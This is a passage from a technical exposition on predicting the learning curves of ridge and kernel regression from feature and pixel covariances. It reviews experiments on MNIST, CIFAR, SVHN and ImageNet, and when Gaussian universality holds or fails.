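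The method also estimates error only for an already trained model, so it cannot give the error at a larger sample size without extrapolation.

### Why pretrained features work better

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained features fall more slowly than those of random ones, so the pretrained features have a higher effective dimension. Pretraining helps because the features align better with the target, not because it concentrates the data in fewer dimensions.

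In the power-law model, the noiseless error falls as n^(−(b−1)), where b is the exponent of the target's power. Estimating the eigenvalue exponent a directly from the sample eigenvalues is unreliable because their apparent slope changes with n. It is more reliable to estimate a from κ, which is determined by the training inputs and falls as n^(−a) when λ → 0. Once a is known, b can be found from how fast yᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y grows with n. For small λ, this quantity is close to the squared length of ŵ.

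| Dataset and network | Features | a | Predicted exponent, b − 1 | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.66 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 1.35 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Random | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
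| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Pretrained | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | Pretrained | 1.20 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

(One of the paper's tables prints the last measured exponent as 0.985, but another gives 0.099.)

On CIFAR-10, ten times as much data reduces the error by 13% with random features and by 31% with pretrained ones. In both cases, the true weights are larger along weaker eigenvectors. According to the fitted power laws, the squared weight along the thousandth eigenvector is about 25 times that along the first for random features, but less than twice as large for pretrained ones. With random features, much more of the target therefore lies in directions that take many examples to learn.

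### Measured covariances and true labels

Predicting a whole learning curve, rather than the error of one trained model, requires the population covariance and the target. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, estimated both from all 70,000 images of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They then trained on random subsets and compared the errors with the formula's predictions.

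The ridge formula depends on the labels only through the average of y² and the average of y times the feature vector. With enough features, many linear functions can fit all 70,000 labels exactly, but they all share these two averages and so lead to the same prediction. We can therefore use the formula without finding the "true" function behind the labels.

The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with λ = 0.01. Loureiro and colleagues used four sets of inputs: raw pixels, 1953 random features, 1953 features from a scattering transform (a fixed cascade of wavelet filters), and the kernel that random features approach as their number grows. In each case, the predicted curve followed the average of ten runs and had its double descent peak in the right place.

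For Fashion-MNIST, Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it, and used the 2352 outputs of its last hidden layer as features at several stages of training. The formula again matched both the training and the test errors. After 200 passes through the data, the feature covariance had rank 380, so the interpolation threshold should move from about 2352 examples to about 380. The network had trained on the full dataset, including the images later used for testing, so the errors are too optimistic as estimates of performance on new clothes. This does not invalidate the comparison with theory, which used the same features.

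The predictions became less accurate as n approached 70,000. In the theory, a student with enough examples can recover the target exactly and reach zero error, but some error remains on real images.

A model trained with squared loss and evaluated by squared error can pass this test even if its features are not close to Gaussian. The theory failed when Loureiro and colleagues kept the Fashion-MNIST models but measured the fraction of images misclassified.

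Logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with animals as one class and everything else as the other, did not follow the theory either. At n = 2048 and d = 1024, the distribution of scores differed from the predicted one, especially in the tails. The theory was accurate for similar images from a generative network. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images, because the photographs had their true labels, whereas a trained neural network had labelled the generated images.

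### Why random labels make agreement easier

Pesce and colleagues kept real images but replaced the labels. They drew the true weights w* at random and set each label y to w*·x plus noise, or to the sign of that sum for classification. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, mostly after passing through a layer of random features.

With random features and almost no penalty, the test errors of ridge and logistic regression matched the theory for Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, so Pesce and colleagues did not need to measure the covariance Σ. The sample size at which the classes stop being separable also matched. With penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, the theory matched once they used the measured covariance. The table compares these results with those for true labels.

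| Images and features | Labels | Method | Does Gaussian theory predict the test error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, several kinds of features | True | Ridge, squared error | Yes, unless n is close to the dataset size |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned features | True | Ridge, fraction misclassified | No |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | True | Logistic regression | No |
| Generated CIFAR-like images, learned features | From a trained network | Logistic regression | Yes |
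| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, random features | Random | Ridge and logistic regression | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale pixels or scattering features | Random | Ridge | No |

Generating labels from a random w* removes the main difficulty with classification. To predict an image's class, a good model has to use the directions that separate the classes, and the data are often far from Gaussian along those directions. A random w* has little overlap with them. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the ten class centres span at most ten directions, which contain on average about 1.3% of the squared length of a random vector. The true score w*·x also adds up many pixels with weights of similar size, which helps make it nearly normal.

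The random target is also exactly linear, with independent noise, as the theory assumes. A true label depends on the image in some unknown nonlinear way, and the part that no linear model can capture acts as noise that may not be independent of the image. Agreement on random labels therefore supports the theory's assumptions about the inputs, but is little evidence of how well the theory would predict results on the true labels.

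In the last row of the table, the test error of ridge regression on CIFAR-10 without random features departed clearly from the prediction, even though the loss was squared and the target linear. Pesce and colleagues attribute this to groups of images with different covariances. Differences in contrast between images would have a similar effect, because the formula fails when some input vectors are much longer than others. Random features can remove these differences in length. The sign function, one of the activations in the study, turns every image into a list of +1s and −1s, so all feature vectors have the same length.

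The training error in that experiment still matched the theory perfectly, as it would for almost any inputs in least squares with more examples than dimensions.

### Predicting learning curves from pixel statistics

Measuring the covariance of the features requires a dataset much larger than the training sets of interest. Karkada and colleagues predicted test error from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a kernel matrix for 25,000 images, and the predictions got worse as n approached 25,000. In 2025 they proposed calculating the feature covariance from the covariance of the pixels instead.

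Their rule is easiest to derive for a single normal input x with variance s and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the width of the kernel. Apart from a common factor that is close to 1 for large σ, the kernel has the features

1, x/σ, x²/(√2 σ²), …

Each feature is much smaller than the one before it when σ² is far larger than s. The first principal direction is therefore nearly the constant 1, and the second is nearly x. The third must be uncorrelated with the constant, so x² becomes x² − s. Continuing this way produces the Hermite polynomials, and each eigenvalue is about s/σ² times the previous one. With inputs uniform on an interval, the same steps would produce the Legendre polynomials instead.

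For images, the rule uses products of Hermite polynomials in the principal coordinates of the pixels. Each eigenvalue is again a product of variances times a constant that depends on the degree. Karkada and colleagues call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. They prove it for Gaussian inputs in two limits, one for wide Gaussian kernels and one for other kernels whose constants fall quickly as the degree increases.

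They identify three conditions for the rule to work well:

- **The constants must fall quickly with the degree.** A narrow kernel violates this condition. For a standard normal input and σ = 4, the rule gives a ratio of 0.0625 between successive eigenvalues, and the exact value is 0.056. For σ = 1, the rule gives a ratio of 1, so the eigenvalues never fall, while the exact ratio is 0.38.
- **Some kernels need high-dimensional data.** The relevant measure is (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), and about 20 is usually enough. The rule treats all inputs as if they had the same length, and for Gaussian data the squared length varies by a fraction √(2/20), or 32%, at this dimension. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), needs this condition because it has a sharp peak at x = x′. The smooth Gaussian kernel does not.
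- **The data must be "Gaussian enough".** Karkada and colleagues do not define this precisely, but they look at histograms of the leading principal coordinates.

The second condition is harder to meet than one would expect from the number of pixels. CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, has 3072 pixel values per image but an effective dimension of only about 9. For kernels that needed a higher effective dimension, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the principal coordinates and rescaled each image to the same length. This raised the effective dimension to about 21 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and to about 40 for small versions of ImageNet photographs. Without the rescaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on true labels did not match experiment.

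The theory also requires the target's coefficient on each polynomial. Karkada and colleagues estimated these coefficients from 80,000 labelled images, using 30,000 polynomials. The polynomials would be uncorrelated on Gaussian data, but they are correlated on real images, so a simple estimate counts part of the target more than once. Karkada and colleagues corrected for this by removing the overlaps one polynomial at a time. Without this correction, the predicted learning curves for real targets were often far off. The approach needs many labels, but the coefficients can be reused for any kernel or penalty.

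With these measurements, the predicted curves closely followed the test errors of kernel regression. The tasks with true labels included distinguishing vehicles from animals on CIFAR-5m, and even from odd numbers or prime from composite numbers on SVHN. On ImageNet, Karkada and colleagues predicted how many images a Laplace kernel needs to learn various polynomials of the principal coordinates to a squared error of 0.5. Their predictions were about right for both the number of images and the rate at which it grows. Modeling the pixels as Gaussian with equal variance in every direction gave much worse predictions, so the unequal variances are essential.

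These results go further than the earlier ones because they don't require computing the kernel's eigenvalues from data. However, some of the tests use CIFAR-5m, a set of images produced by a generative network trained on CIFAR-10. Such images may be closer to the theory's assumptions than real photographs are.

The rule worked less well on simpler data. Karkada and colleagues compared four datasets, using a Gaussian kernel of width 3 and 8000 samples from each. The leading coordinates were fairly close to normal for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN, even less so for MNIST, and not at all normal for a table of mushroom characteristics. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions became less accurate in the same order. For the mushroom data, the predictions showed roughly the right trend but had the wrong values.

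### A non-Gaussian score on MNIST

In 2026, *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* examined how non-Gaussian pixels affect classification of MNIST digits, with 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The distribution of test scores clearly differed from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Since each class contains two different digits, more than one peak per class would not be surprising.

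Assuming that the score was normally distributed led to incorrect performance predictions. Replacing the images with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance also changed the performance substantially. The corrected theory approximates the score by μ·x plus Gaussian noise and keeps the actual distribution of μ·x. Its predictions matched both the score's distribution and the measured performance.

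The correction needs more information than the Gaussian formula because it averages over the real distribution of the images along the direction μ. This result comes from a single task on a dataset that Karkada and colleagues found relatively far from Gaussian, so it shows that the correction can work on real data but not how often it is needed.

### Networks that learn their own features

All the successful predictions so far are for models that train one layer of weights on fixed features. When the features come from a trained network, the theory takes them as given and does not explain how the network learned them.

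To measure how much performance this leaves out, Wei and colleagues compared three ways to use a pretrained network on a new dataset: fitting a linear model to the outputs of its last hidden layer, fitting a linear model to the derivatives at the pretrained weights, and training all its weights further.

| Dataset and network | Linear model on last layer | Linear model on derivatives | Train all weights |
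|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

Each entry is the percentage of test images misclassified. The derivative features come much closer to the full network's error than the last layer does, but on Food-101 their error is still six percentage points higher than the full network's. Nearly all the useful representation in these models comes from the earlier training on ImageNet.

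Networks that learn features can still depend mainly on means and covariances at first. Maria Refinetti and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10, which preserve only the mean and covariance of each class. Early in training, networks trained on the copies classified real test images about as well as those trained on the real dataset. Later, the networks trained on real images became more accurate than the others because they had begun to use higher-order statistics, such as how three or more pixels vary together.

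A Gaussian copy can lose all the information that separates two classes. Suppose an input has three independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its label is their product. Within each class, every coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and every pair is uncorrelated. The Gaussian copies of the two classes therefore have the same distribution, so no method could tell them apart, although multiplying the coordinates classifies the original data perfectly.

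Nora Belrose and colleagues found further evidence in 2024 by editing images of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the second class.

Karkada and colleagues studied the target instead of the inputs. They trained three-layer ReLU networks, with settings that let the features change, on individual Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images, and measured how long each network took to reach a squared error of 0.1. The polynomial's kernel eigenvalue predicted this time well, even though the networks were not kernel methods. The networks learned low-degree polynomials of the strongest principal coordinates fastest.

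In these networks, however, the learning time was proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, whereas for a kernel with fixed features it is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn, not 100. The kernel calculation correctly predicts the order in which polynomials are learned but overestimates how much longer those with smaller eigenvalues take.

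Apart from the mushroom table, the tests of the error formulas described here all use images. Text could behave differently because many words are rare, and Sous and Winer's model suggests that rare features slow learning far more than one would predict from their covariance. Belrose and colleagues found a similar order of learning in language models, which learn the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences before longer patterns, but this finding does not test whether the ridge formula would predict the error of a linear model trained on text features.
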